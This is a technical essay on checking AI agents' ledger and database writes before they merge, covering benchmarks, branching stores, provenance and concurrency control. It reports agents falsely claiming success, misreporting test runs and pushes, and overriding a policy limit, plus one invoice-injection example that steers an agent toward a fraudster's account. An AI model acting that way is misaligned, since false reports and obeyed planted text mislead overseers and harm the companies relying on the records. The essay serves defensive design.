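# Validating agent-written records before they merge into a shared system of record

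## What is being checked and how agent-written records go wrong

A system of record is the store that an organisation treats as the authority on some fact. Examples are a company's ledger for what it owes its suppliers, a hospital's patient record for which drugs a patient must not have, and the main branch of a code repository for what the software does. Reports, spreadsheets and search indexes usually hold copies of the same facts, and these copies come to disagree because of bugs, differing definitions and delays between updates. When they do, the organisation treats the system of record as correct. An error there is worse than an error in a copy, because people and programs will "correct" the copies to match it.

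AI agents now write into these stores. An agent here is an AI model that can create or change records because it acts through tools, such as a function that looks up an order or one that posts a ledger entry. If many agents write straight into one ledger, everyone sees their half-finished work and the agents can overwrite each other. One remedy, long familiar from software development, is to let each agent write on a branch (an isolated version of the data that other readers do not see) and to combine the results later. The agent's work is a proposal until this later step, the merge, makes it part of the system of record.

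The merge is the last point at which a wrong proposal is easy to stop. Until then, somebody can discard it and have the agent or a clerk do the job again. Once it is merged, others act on it. The payment run sends the money, the monthly report includes the amount, and another agent bases three more entries on it. Undoing the error then means finding all of those as well.

Uncaught errors also accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 language models on long document-editing workflows in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even the strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted 25% of the content on average. The errors were sparse but severe, and they occurred without warning.

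### Five kinds of bad proposal

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, a company's agents read supplier invoices and post 10,000 entries a day to its accounts. Of these, 200 are wrong, with five kinds of error among them.

| Kind | What is wrong with it | Example | Entries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | It breaks the required format or another written rule that a program can test | The entry has no supplier number, or its two sides do not add up to the same amount | 40 |
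| Conflicting | It clashes with another write to the same record | Two agents enter the same invoice, one with freight and one without | 20 |
| Outdated | It rests on data that changed after the agent read it | The agent charges a project that closed an hour after it read the project list | 20 |
| Plausible but wrong | It is well formed, breaks no written rule, conflicts with nothing, and misstates the facts | See the pumps below | 110 |
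| Manipulated | Somebody, or another agent, caused the falsehood on purpose | Hidden text in an invoice file leads the agent to enter a fraudster's bank account | 10 |

One of the 110 plausible but wrong entries records 12 pumps at 400 dollars each, or 4,800 dollars. The supplier billed for 12, but only 10 arrived, so the company owes 4,000 dollars. The entry balances because it adds 4,800 dollars to both the value of the stock and the company's debts. The supplier exists, the multiplication is right, and no other agent has touched the invoice. Rereading the invoice would not help either, since the agent copied it faithfully. The warehouse's count of the pumps delivered would reveal the error, and matching invoices to deliveries is an old accounting control.

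Each kind of wrong entry requires a checker to look at different information. A malformed entry can be detected from the entry alone. To find a conflict, the checker needs the other writes, and to find an outdated entry, it needs to know which version of the data the agent read. For the pumps, it needs information from outside the database. Manipulated entries can look like any of the other kinds, but a competent manipulator will try to make them plausible and will change tactics after learning what the checks detect. The invented company counts each wrong entry once, under the kind that fits best.

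Whether an entry counts as malformed or as plausible but wrong depends partly on how much of its policy an organisation has turned into executable rules. If a company's limit on payments to new suppliers exists only in a manual, an entry that exceeds it will pass every automatic check. Once a programmer writes the limit into the system, the same entry counts as malformed.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

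We can judge how well any check works by its catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals it stops, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of correct proposals it stops.

$$\text{catch rate}=\frac{\text{wrong proposals stopped}}{\text{all wrong proposals}}\qquad \text{false alarm rate}=\frac{\text{correct proposals stopped}}{\text{all correct proposals}}$$

The catch rate and the false alarm rate each mean little alone, because both are 100% for a check that stops every record. Overall accuracy is no better, because at the invented company a check that approves every record is right 98% of the time.

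An overall catch rate can also hide which kinds of error a check misses. Suppose a format check stops all 40 malformed entries and nothing else. It catches 40 of the 200 bad entries, or 20%, but none of the plausible but wrong ones. Adding checks that catch every conflicting and outdated entry would double the overall rate to 40%, yet the pump entry and 119 other wrong entries would still be among the 9,920 that merge. A catch rate should therefore be reported with the kind of error it covers.

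False alarms matter because correct entries outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Suppose a check for plausible but wrong entries catches half of them, or 55 a day. If it also stops only 1% of correct entries, that adds 98 false alarms a day. The clerk who reviews the 153 stopped entries will find that nearly two thirds are correct, and may well start approving them with little scrutiny.

### Valid structure, wrong values

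The invoice job mainly involves copying values from a document into a fixed structure. Current models rarely produce malformed output on this kind of task, but they return wrong values far more often. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema (the fields an answer must have and the type of each), then compared every returned value with a reference answer. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time but matched the reference in every field only 46.9% of the time. These averages give complex schemas more weight. The best score any model reached for individual values was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text extracted from page images and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

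Those scores probably overstate the harm. They count "United States" as an error where the reference has "American", and they also count a correct list in a different order as an error. The team also turned off the models' reasoning where it could. Still, the models did invent some details. One response gave a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist", and every schema validator would accept that answer. On a similar test with PDF files, *ExtractBench* (2026), models in one subject area produced valid output 90% of the time but passed 12.5% of the time.

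### What agents leave in the database

Unlike extraction tests, which grade an answer, ThinkingBox-Bench, released in August 2026, grades the database that the agent leaves behind. Its 507 tasks use fictional settings in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each run starts from the same known records. The agent searches policy documents, changes records through tools, and talks to a user simulated by another model, which supplies most details only when asked. A program then compares the final database with the one state that the task's designers consider correct. Any wrong, missing or extra change fails the run, whatever steps the agent took. For 30 tasks, a model also checks one point in the agent's final reply.

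Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports the first results for 12 models, each run 20 times per task. GPT-5.4 did best, passing 65.36% of its runs, but it passed all 20 runs on only 128 tasks (25.25%). Mistral-Large-3 came last with 4.66%.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, extended the comparison to 18 models, adding Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-27B and MiniMax-M2.5. These are the seven that passed more than half of their runs, with figures from Li and colleagues:

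| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed in all 20 trials | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 | 54 |

The last two columns are more useful than the first for deciding how to check records. If every run of GPT-5.4 had the same independent 65.36% chance of passing, it would pass 20 in a row about 0.02% of the time (0.6536 to the power of 20). It did so on a quarter of the tasks, so its failures cluster on particular tasks. The clustering is much stronger with GPT-6 Astra, which always passed 231 tasks, never passed 147, and gave mixed results on only 129, compared with 334 for GPT-5.4. Running GPT-5.4 twice and comparing the databases would expose a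 fair number of its errors, because the runs would often disagree. This check would be less effective for GPT-6 Astra, which more often fails both times and may well leave the same wrong record.

Microsoft classified 12.1% of failed runs, averaged across models, as "wrong state change", meaning that a tool successfully changed a record but the change was wrong. Li and colleagues got 10.3% with a larger set of models. These figures can undercount the failures that leave a bad record, because a run gets this label only if no earlier label fits. For example, a run with a tool error that the agent never repaired counts as a tool problem even if the agent also wrote something false.

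Li and colleagues examined the databases after 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that 98.95% of the runs had left the database in an incorrect state. In 77.61%, at least one field had the wrong value. Some of these were old values that the agent had failed to update, so this figure is not a count of false entries. In 43.30%, there was an extra change that nobody wanted. Most of the failed runs nevertheless looked normal. In 80.88%, the agent had called a tool that changes records and had ended the conversation cleanly, and in 67.24% the last tool response was also free of errors. A supervisor who checked only those signs would catch about a third of the failures.

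In one published failure, a car-insurance customer with a payment seven days overdue asked for more time. The agent confirmed her identity and looked up her history, which showed two payment arrangements in the past 12 months, the most that the policy manual allows for her class of customer. It then granted a third, moved the due date and marked the support ticket as solved. The billing tool did not enforce the limit, and every tool call that changed a record succeeded.

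An agent's own report of success is poor evidence too. In an example from Microsoft, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room, and the agent confirms the request but leaves the field on the booking empty. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and looks for it in 9,876 customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. Among the runs that failed, the agent claimed to have completed the job in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases. The share was 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, but Advani acknowledges that this is only one domain and may differ in other ways. A check at the merge can't catch false success if the agent never wrote the record, because there is no proposal to inspect.

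### Accounting work

The benchmark closest to the invoice example is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026). For it, 42 accounting experts built ten synthetic companies, each frozen at the end of a month, and wrote 160 tasks such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. An agent gets a short request and has to find the relevant files itself. A grading model then marks the agent's final answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, 13.7 per task on average.

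Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria, the most of the nine models, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 (52.6%), GPT-5.6 Sol (51.5%), Claude Opus 4.8 (48.0%), GLM-5.2 (42.7%), Grok 4.5 (40.8%), Kimi K2.7 Code (37.0%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (32.4%) and Qwen3.5-397B (24.4%). The models got whole tasks right much less often. Each model tried each task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. On the 26 data-entry tasks, which are the closest to posting invoices, Claude Fable 5 met 58.6% of the criteria.

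Benchek and colleagues also classified the causes of failure in 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Faulty reasoning accounted for 59% to 79% of the failures, depending on the model, and tool use accounted for none. Typically the agent found the right documents but then applied the wrong basis or the wrong authority. Claude Fable 5, for instance, mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released a restricted balance of 15,000 dollars.

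A practice task about a law firm is even more similar to the pumps example. The firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when they belonged in an account for costs advanced to clients. Muse Spark 1.1 compared that account with its supporting ledger and reported that they reconciled. Both showed zero because the fees were missing from both.

Newer models score higher on the accounting benchmark. Mercor, which runs it, describes a revised set of 100 tasks on its current page, *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranks Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.5% of the criteria met, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (70.7%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (70.4%). Because the tasks changed along with the models, the rise from 56.4% is not a clean measure of progress. According to Mercor, even the best models fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first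 try. Mercor also lists results for τ³-Banking, a customer-support test that, like ThinkingBox-Bench, grades what happens in the underlying system. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads that test with 59.8%.

### From a benchmark to a deployed system

None of these percentages estimates how many wrong proposals a working system will produce, if only because of how the tasks were chosen. Benchek and colleagues started from 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models scored consistently high on them, and kept the companies whose tasks were hardest. That makes sense for ranking models, but the failure rate then depends partly on the selection. Li and colleagues say that their 507 tasks are not a representative sample of office work. They kept only tasks with a single correct outcome, and their simulated users cooperate and do not change their minds, which probably makes the job easier than with real customers.

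A benchmark run is also a bigger job than posting a single invoice, because it usually involves several changes to the records and one mistake fails the whole run. If a run needed four independent writes and the agent got each one right 90% of the time, it would pass 66% of the time, which is about the score of the leaders on ThinkingBox-Bench. Results also vary by subject. Claude Opus 5 passed 80.71% of its retail runs and 49.95% of its travel runs, so one department's pass rate may be little help in predicting another's.

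A pass rate can also overstate an agent's reliability. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined successes on τ-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark, and found that 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model, involved procedural violations that the pass rate did not reflect. An agent that skips a required approval can still reach the right result by chance, but it will not always do so.

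A benchmark lets the agent write directly to the database, with no checks in between. At best, its failure rate estimates how often bad records reach the merge. The number that get merged also depends on how many of them the checks catch.

The pattern of failures probably generalizes better than their frequency, because it appears in tests with different tasks, models and graders. The output is nearly always well formed, but the values are often wrong, and the agent often finishes as if it had succeeded. That is why plausible but wrong entries make up more than half of the errors at the invented company, although the exact share and the overall error rate of 2% were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A real company would have to measure both by checking a sample of its own entries against the facts.

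## Keeping agent writes on a separate branch, with their evidence attached

The usual way to check an agent's writes before they merge is a routine data engineers call write-audit-publish. In the documentation for Apache Iceberg, an open format for large tables, an engineer first forks an audit branch from the table's current version, and new rows go only to that branch. A validation job then tests the branch. If the tests pass, one command updates the main version to match the branch.

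A branch provides time to examine a fixed set of changes and an easy way to reject them, since deleting the branch leaves nothing to clean up. But without checks, all 200 of the invented company's daily errors would still merge, only a little later.

A separate branch protects the main ledger only if the agent has no other route to it, such as a database password left in its settings. Deleting the branch also can't undo external actions the agent has taken, such as emailing a supplier or starting a bank transfer. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling changes to agents' stored data, therefore recommends that the agent record such an action as an intention, which the system carries out after the merge.

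### GitLake

*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a branching system in commercial use on the platform of a company called Bauplan. Bauplan's customers run data pipelines (programs that compute tables from other tables) on a lakehouse, which keeps its tables as files in cloud storage.

Every write to an Iceberg table produces a snapshot, a list of the files that make up the table at that moment. GitLake extends this to the whole store by saving a commit with each write. The commit lists the current snapshot of every table and points to the previous commit. A branch is a name that points to a commit, so creating one copies no data. When an agent writes to its branch, the system adds new files and a new commit and moves that branch's pointer, but the main branch's pointer doesn't move. To merge, the system creates a commit on main that includes the branch's new snapshots.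 The data files stay where they are, so merging takes little work even for large tables.

Pointers also solve the problem of half-finished work. Suppose the invented company runs a nightly pipeline that builds three tables in order: approved invoices, the balance owed to each supplier, and the list of payments to make. One night it updates the invoices and then crashes. If it was writing directly to main, main now combines tonight's invoices with last night's balances and payments. Each table is valid on its own, so checking one table at a time will find nothing wrong. A manager who compares invoices with payments will get a wrong answer and no hint that the run failed.

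GitLake prevents this by giving each run a temporary branch. The same team sets out the protocol in an earlier paper, *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026):

1. The system forks a temporary branch from the target branch.
2. The pipeline writes all its tables there.
3. The system runs the data tests on that branch.
4. If nothing has failed, the system merges the branch and deletes it.

The merge is a single update to the catalog that holds the pointers, so readers get all three new tables or none of them. After a crash, main still holds last night's consistent set. The failed branch stays open so somebody can find out what went wrong.

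That leftover branch turned out to be a hazard. The team modeled a simplified version of the design in Alloy, a tool that exhaustively searches small cases for violations of a stated property, and Alloy found a counterexample. In it, a run fails after writing its first table. A second agent forks its own branch from the failed run's open branch, does some other work successfully and merges into main. The merge brings in everything that main lacks, including the failed run's first table, so main becomes inconsistent even though the failed run never merged.

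Hiding failed branches would prevent this problem, but agents could no longer reuse the correct work on them. For example, if the invoices table is correct and only the balance calculation had a bug, an agent with access to the branch could fix the bug without recomputing the invoices. Sheng and colleagues don't decide whether failed branches should be hidden. A compromise would be to let agents fork from a failed run but block the merge until the remaining steps of the original pipeline have succeeded on the new branch. The commits already point to their predecessors, so the system could tell which branches this rule applies to.

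In production, Bauplan's customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, and creating one takes around 80 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Only about ten in 100,000 merge attempts conflict. I would not expect the conflict rate to be that low for a ledger, because GitLake's tables are generated by code and conflicts arise only when people or agents change the same code at the same time. Invoice agents edit individual records and can conflict on any of them.

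### Branches in ordinary databases

A company's ledger usually sits in a transactional database, where agents change a few rows at a time. GitLake's developers say its protocol suits such frequent small updates less well. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested how databases with built-in branching perform when agents use them. Its five workloads imitate software development, failure reproduction, data cleaning, a tree search over possible plans, and a simulation with 1,000 branches. In each, the agent repeatedly forks a branch, changes data, runs queries to judge the result, and may delete the branch.

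None of the six setups completed all five workloads within two hours. Neon, a hosted version of the PostgreSQL database, gives every branch its own computing instance. Its queries stayed fast, but the service allowed only 20 live branches at once. Neon finished 26 of 200 data-cleaning steps and 33 of 1,000 tree-search steps. Dolt runs all branches in one process and creates them almost instantly. It completed three workloads and 170 of the 1,000 tree-search steps, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated.

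Posting invoices is a simpler use of branches than the benchmark's tree search. An invoice branch forks from main, holds a few rows and lasts only a short time, while a tree search creates branches from other branches, many levels deep. The benchmark also has no merge phase, so it provides little evidence about merging, the step that matters most here.

Newer systems need much less time and storage to create a branch. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cloned a 100 GB table in 0.2 seconds using 314 KB of storage, while a full copy took 115 seconds and 34 GB. Their system finished the 1,000-branch simulation in 400 seconds, while Dolt had not finished after two hours. Their system can also list the differences between two versions row by row. With 1,000 changed rows in that table, this took 0.19 seconds, compared with 316 seconds for an equivalent handwritten query, so a reviewer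 can quickly see what an agent changed.

*Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) completed all five BranchBench workloads and also coordinates merges across separate stores. An invoice may involve a ledger entry in a database, a scanned file in a file system and an entry in a search index. If the three merge separately, a reader can find an entry whose document is not there yet. To prevent this, Chronos first checks that the changes it previewed are still current, then writes them to every store in hidden form, and finally makes them all visible with one update to its own metadata.

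In a test by Zhou and colleagues, agents investigated incidents and published reports across three stores while a monitor looked for reports with missing counterparts. With 32 agents and separate merges, only 10 finished cleanly and the monitor recorded 154 violations. Chronos had no violations, even with 128 agents. Making the agents take turns also prevented violations, but 32 agents then needed 6,876 seconds instead of 378.

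### Cheaper alternatives to a branch

A company can also hold proposals back without a branching database.

| Method | Cost | Isolation | What a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging table: the agent adds rows to a separate table, and a job copies approved rows across | Low at first, but somebody must write and maintain the copying job | Good for new rows, awkward for changes to existing ones | The proposed rows, but not their effect on totals unless somebody writes a special query |
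| Database branch | Little storage, but the database must support it | Complete for the data in that database | Every added, changed or deleted row, and any report run on the branch |
| Pull request: a branch with a description, comments and an approval step | The branch plus reviewers' time | Same as the branch | The changes, the test results and the agent's explanation |
| Dry run: the system calculates the changes and displays them without saving them | Very low | Complete, but nothing remains for later checks to query | The changes as they stood at the time of the preview |

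A staging table may well be enough for simple invoices, which mostly add new rows. A branch becomes worth the extra work when the agent changes existing records or several tables at once.

If an agent repeats its work after a dry run is approved, the result may differ from what the reviewer saw, because a model does not always produce the same output. The system should save the changes from the dry run and apply exactly those, after confirming that the underlying data has not changed. Leaving a database transaction open during the review is not a substitute because, as Ang and colleagues explain, long transactions force the database to retain old row versions and give the reviewer no durable, named branch to return to.

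### When review can't keep up

When branches are easy to create, agents can produce more proposals than anyone can read. Sheng and colleagues warn that verification will soon be the bottleneck if people must review every analysis before it merges. At the invented company, spending one minute on each entry would take 167 hours a day, the work of about 21 full-time clerks.

*Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Tagliabue, 2026) suggests letting people get some answers without waiting for a merge. Its prototype runs a question against several unmerged branches. For a number, it shows the result from each branch. For a yes-or-no question, it answers true or false if all branches agree and "mixed" if they don't. For a list, it shows the differences. If three agents forecast tomorrow's sales, they may all predict some purchases but disagree on whether more than 2% of visitors will buy.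 A manager can rely on the prediction they share before the disagreement is resolved.

Treating a claim as true when all branches agree is reasonable for forecasts but riskier for a ledger. If a company owes a supplier 4,000 dollars but three agents copy 4,800 from the same pump invoice, all three branches will contain the wrong debt. When asked whether the company owes more than 4,500, the system would answer "true" because the branches agree, even though the agents all read the same document.

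### What a proposal should carry

A reviewer who sees only two ledger lines for 4,800 dollars can't do much with them. In He and Yu's design, each signed proposal has a unique identifier and names the branch it targets, the exact version it expects to replace, the operations in order, and the evidence required for approval. For an invoice, the proposal should also identify the agent and its model version, the sources it read, and the conditions that justify the entry. The pump proposal might look like this:

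| Item | Content for the pump invoice | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Invoice agent 7, with the versions of its model and instructions | The system |
| Starting point | Ledger version 88,214 | The system |
| Change | Add 4,800 dollars to stock and 4,800 dollars to debts | The agent |
| Sources read | Invoice file and its digital fingerprint; supplier record, version 14; purchase order, version 3 | The system |
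| Supporting documents | Links to the invoice line and the order line for 12 pumps at 400 dollars | The agent |
| Conditions | The supplier is active; nobody has entered this invoice before; the price matches the order; the 12 pumps arrived | Company policy |

The sources don't include the warehouse's delivery record, so nothing supports the last condition. This gap doesn't prove the entry wrong, because the agent would have left the same gap if all 12 pumps had arrived. But a program can detect the gap, even though it can't detect the false amount from the entry alone. The company could refuse to merge a stock purchase without a delivery record.

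That depends on who writes the conditions. An agent that never thought of checking the delivery would probably not list it as a condition either, so the company should set the list for each type of entry. He and Yu also have a trusted service fetch the evidence instead of the agent. The service returns each required item or an authenticated notice that it is missing, which stops an agent from leaving out an inconvenient document.

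An entry can be false even when its evidence file is complete. The agent might open the delivery record and misread 10 as 12, and the list of sources would not show the mistake. *Pollard* (2026), a system that records and controls agents' actions, logs which operations ran but explicitly does not infer whether the evidence supports a claim.

### Who should write the provenance

Provenance is the stored account of where a record came from, including its author, its sources and the steps taken. An account written by the agent is easy to get, but it can be as unreliable as the agent's reports of success. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with logs of their sessions. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained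 no push command.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches between descriptions and code on a larger scale. Their program flagged 406 of 23,247 pull requests by agents (1.7%). The true share is uncertain, since the program found only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. People also classified the faults in 432 descriptions that were at least partly inaccurate. The most common, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that the agent had not made. Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others, so 115 flagged pull requests were merged.

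*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match their changes. This helps reviewers, but it also encourages them to stop checking the descriptions.

The system should record what happens while the agent works. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) wraps the functions an agent calls so that each call automatically stores its inputs and outputs. SLSA, a specification for protecting software from tampering, similarly requires the build system, not the customer whose software it builds, to generate the provenance.

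Only the agent can supply some information, above all its reasons. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defends collecting these reasons and compares them to doctors' case notes. It also warns that an agent may invent a coherent story afterwards or fill the fields with plausible but empty text, so it pairs the agent's stated reasons with an independent record.

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that keeps two separate records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses and decisions. The application tracks the agent's actions, fingerprints every file they touch and writes a log, and the agent has no tool for writing to that log. When a notebook entry cites a file, the application can mark the file as current, stale or unverified. In a ledger, such labels could show a reviewer that a purchase order had changed since the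 agent read it.

Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that the log has gaps. It does not yet capture which software versions an analysis ran on, so that information still comes from files the agent writes. The log also sits in the project folder where the agent works and can run commands. A company should keep its own log in a store that the agent's credentials can't reach.

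## Merging writes that conflict or rest on outdated information

If a proposal records which version of each source its agent read, a program can check at merge time what has changed since. It must then decide whether the changes matter and what to do with the proposal.

Database designers worked on the problem of conflicting and outdated writes long before AI agents existed. Their methods differ in what counts as a conflict and what happens to the write that loses.

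### Optimistic concurrency control

The traditional safeguard is a lock, where a program reserves the records it needs and everyone else waits until it finishes. Locks work poorly for agents because an agent may spend minutes on an invoice, or days if a manager has to approve it.

Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed doing without locks and hoping that conflicts are rare. In their method, a transaction (a group of reads and writes that belong together) has up to three phases:

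1. In the read phase, it reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies.
2. In the validation phase, the system compares the objects it read with the objects that other transactions have written since it began.
3. If there is no overlap, the write phase makes the private copies public.

Any overlap counts as a conflict. The system discards the changes from whichever transaction reaches validation later and restarts that transaction. Suppose an agent reads the project list at 9:00, somebody closes a project at 10:00, and the agent asks to merge at 11:00. The list has changed since the agent read it, so the agent must redo the job, and this time it will see that the project is closed.

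The method guarantees the same result as running the transactions one at a time in some order. If each transaction keeps the data valid on its own, the combination does too. But when two transactions conflict, the method keeps the one that finished first, whether or not it is correct. Suppose two agents enter the same invoice, one correctly with freight and one without. If the entry without freight merges first, the correct one fails validation. Its agent starts over, finds the invoice already in the ledger and stops. This resolves the conflict but leaves a plausible, incorrect record in the ledger. It would be safer to show a clerk both versions whenever their amounts differ.

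Kung and Robinson expected problems with transactions that read for a long time, because the system can keep only a limited history of other writes to check them against. They also saw that a transaction might repeatedly fail validation, and proposed letting it run once more while blocking all other writes. They assumed both problems would be rare, but long reads are normal for agents, and blocking the ledger while a model runs would stop everyone else's work.

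The false alarm rate depends on how precisely the system records what the agent read. If it records only "the ledger", it will flag nearly every proposal as a conflict, since the invented company adds 10,000 entries a day. It will flag few if it records the supplier, the project and the invoice number.

### Bayou's dependency checks

Bayou, a storage system that Xerox researchers built in the 1990s for laptops that were often offline, let applications define what counted as a conflict for each write. Every write included a dependency check, which consisted of a query and its expected result. If a server ran the query and got a different result, it ran the write's merge procedure, a small program that tried to produce an acceptable alternative to the original change.

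To book a room for an hour at 1:30, for example, the calendar program would attach a query for overlapping meetings and specify that it should return none. If the query found one, the merge procedure might try 3:00 and then 9:30 the next morning. If those times were also taken, the procedure wrote the request to an error log for a person to resolve.

A dependency check can be much looser than requiring that no data the program read has changed. For example, transferring 100 dollars from an account that held 150 requires only that the account still hold at least 100. If someone else has spent 10 dollars in the meantime, Kung and Robinson's validation rejects the transfer, while Bayou's check allows it.

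At the invented company, a programmer could attach the check "this project is still open" to every project charge and send the charge to a clerk if the check fails. Using a language model as the merge procedure would be harder, because every Bayou server ran the procedure itself and had to get the same result, which a model doesn't guarantee. A company with one central ledger could run the model once and save its output, but that output would be a new proposal that needs checking like any other.

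### Merging without rejecting anything

Some stores accept every write and reconcile conflicting versions later. Under last-writer-wins, the store keeps the version with the latest timestamp and discards the other. It reports no conflict, and the agent whose write was discarded may never find out.

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is designed so that no update has to be discarded. Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro (2018), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, define it by two properties. Anyone can change any copy of the data without coordinating with the other copies, and two copies that have received the same updates always reach the same state.

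In the simplest example, a counter, each copy sends changes such as "add 5" or "subtract 3" instead of a new balance, and the total is the same whatever order the changes arrive in. Copies can also exchange their whole state and combine it using a function whose result doesn't depend on order or repetition. For example, if the function takes the larger of two numbers, copies that hold 1 and 4 will both end up with 4. *A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) proves that both designs converge if every update eventually reaches every copy.

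Convergence means only that the copies agree. Shapiro and colleagues call two copies equivalent if every query returns the same value on both. If an agent adds 12 pumps to a shared stock counter when only 10 arrived, all the copies will converge on the wrong number.

In programming, too, edits can merge successfully and still be wrong. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), several agents write code in one shared document that uses a CRDT, so their edits never fail to merge. A manual inspection of 60 of the 600 runs found contradictions such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types, at a rate of roughly 5% to 10%. This rate is a preliminary estimate and varied widely between tasks.

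### Three-way merge in Git

Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, merges two branches by comparing each with their last common version, called the merge base. If only one branch changed a passage, Git accepts that change. If both changed it in different ways, this is a textual conflict, and Git puts markers around the passage and stops, as *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) describes. Both versions stay in the file until a person or an agent edits it.

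In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) replayed 5,936 merges between pairs of coding agents' pull requests. The pull requests in each pair edited at least one of the same source files, and both had eventually been merged. Git reported a conflict in 1,252 cases (21.1%).

For a pilot set of 162 conflicts, the team checked whether simple ways of settling them would have produced the code that the repository contained after both merges. Last-writer-wins, which takes the later pull request's version, did so for 49.6% of the conflicting passages, and taking the earlier one's version did so for 28.4%. For 23.8% of the passages, neither version matched the repository's code, nor did keeping both.

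Checking only pull requests that edit the same file can miss many conflicts. In a separate sample, 79 of 167 conflicts arose between pull requests with no edited file in common. This can happen because a pull request lists only the changes since its own starting point. Git compares both branches with the version they share, so it also includes changes that one branch picked up from main and the other didn't. Subramanian and colleagues trained models to predict which pairs would conflict, but they recommend running Git's test on every pair where practical, because the test took a median of 0.02 seconds.

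### Two valid withdrawals, one invalid balance

Suppose a project account holds 100 dollars and must not go below zero. Two agents read the balance on separate branches, and each withdraws 60. Each branch is valid on its own, with 40 dollars left. The table shows what happens when the branches merge, assuming each agent pays out the money after the main store accepts its write.

| Method | What happens at the merge | Recorded balance | Money paid out |
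|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic concurrency control | The second withdrawal fails validation; its agent starts again, finds 40 dollars and stops | 40 | 60 |
| Bayou, with the check "at least 60 dollars left" | The second withdrawal fails its check and goes to the error log | 40 | 60 |
| Last-writer-wins | Both agents write "40", and one write replaces the other | 40 | 120 |
| CRDT counter | Both subtractions count | −20 | 120 |
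| Git, with the balance in a text file | Both branches changed the line to the same text, so Git finds no conflict | 40 | 120 |

The counter breaks the rule, but its balance is accurate, and a check for negative numbers would detect this. Last-writer-wins and Git leave a balance that looks fine but is 60 dollars too high.

### Which rules survive a merge

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, worked out when branches can safely ignore each other and when they can't. Their test is called invariant confluence. It takes a rule (the invariant), the operations that agents may perform, and the way the system merges states. Two branches start from the same valid state and perform any of the operations, as long as each branch remains valid. The operations pass if the merged state is then always valid too:

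$$I(D_1)\ \text{and}\ I(D_2)\ \Rightarrow\ I(D_1\sqcup D_2)$$

Here $D_1$ and $D_2$ are any two states that the branches can reach from a common starting point, $I(D)$ means that state $D$ obeys the rule, and $\sqcup$ is the merge. The two withdrawals fail because each branch obeys the rule with 40 dollars, but a merge that counts both subtractions gives −20. Deposits pass because they can't push a valid balance below zero on either branch or after the merge.

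Bailis and colleagues proved that if the operations pass this test, each branch can check the rule alone and merge later. They also proved that if the operations fail, no system can keep the rule, accept every locally valid write, bring the copies together and avoid waiting all at once. For example, if the two withdrawals happen on servers that can't reach each other, neither server can check whether the other has already paid out 60 dollars. If both accept, the merged balance is −20, but a server that refuses may be turning down a valid withdrawal.

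Applied to a ledger, their results look like this:

| Rule | Operation | Does the rule survive merging? |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry names a supplier | Any | Yes |
| The balance is never negative | Deposit | Yes |
| The balance is never negative | Withdraw | No |
| No invoice number appears twice | Enter the number printed on the invoice | No |
| No entry ID appears twice | Assign an ID from a range reserved for that branch | Yes |
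| Entry numbers form an unbroken sequence | Add an entry | No |
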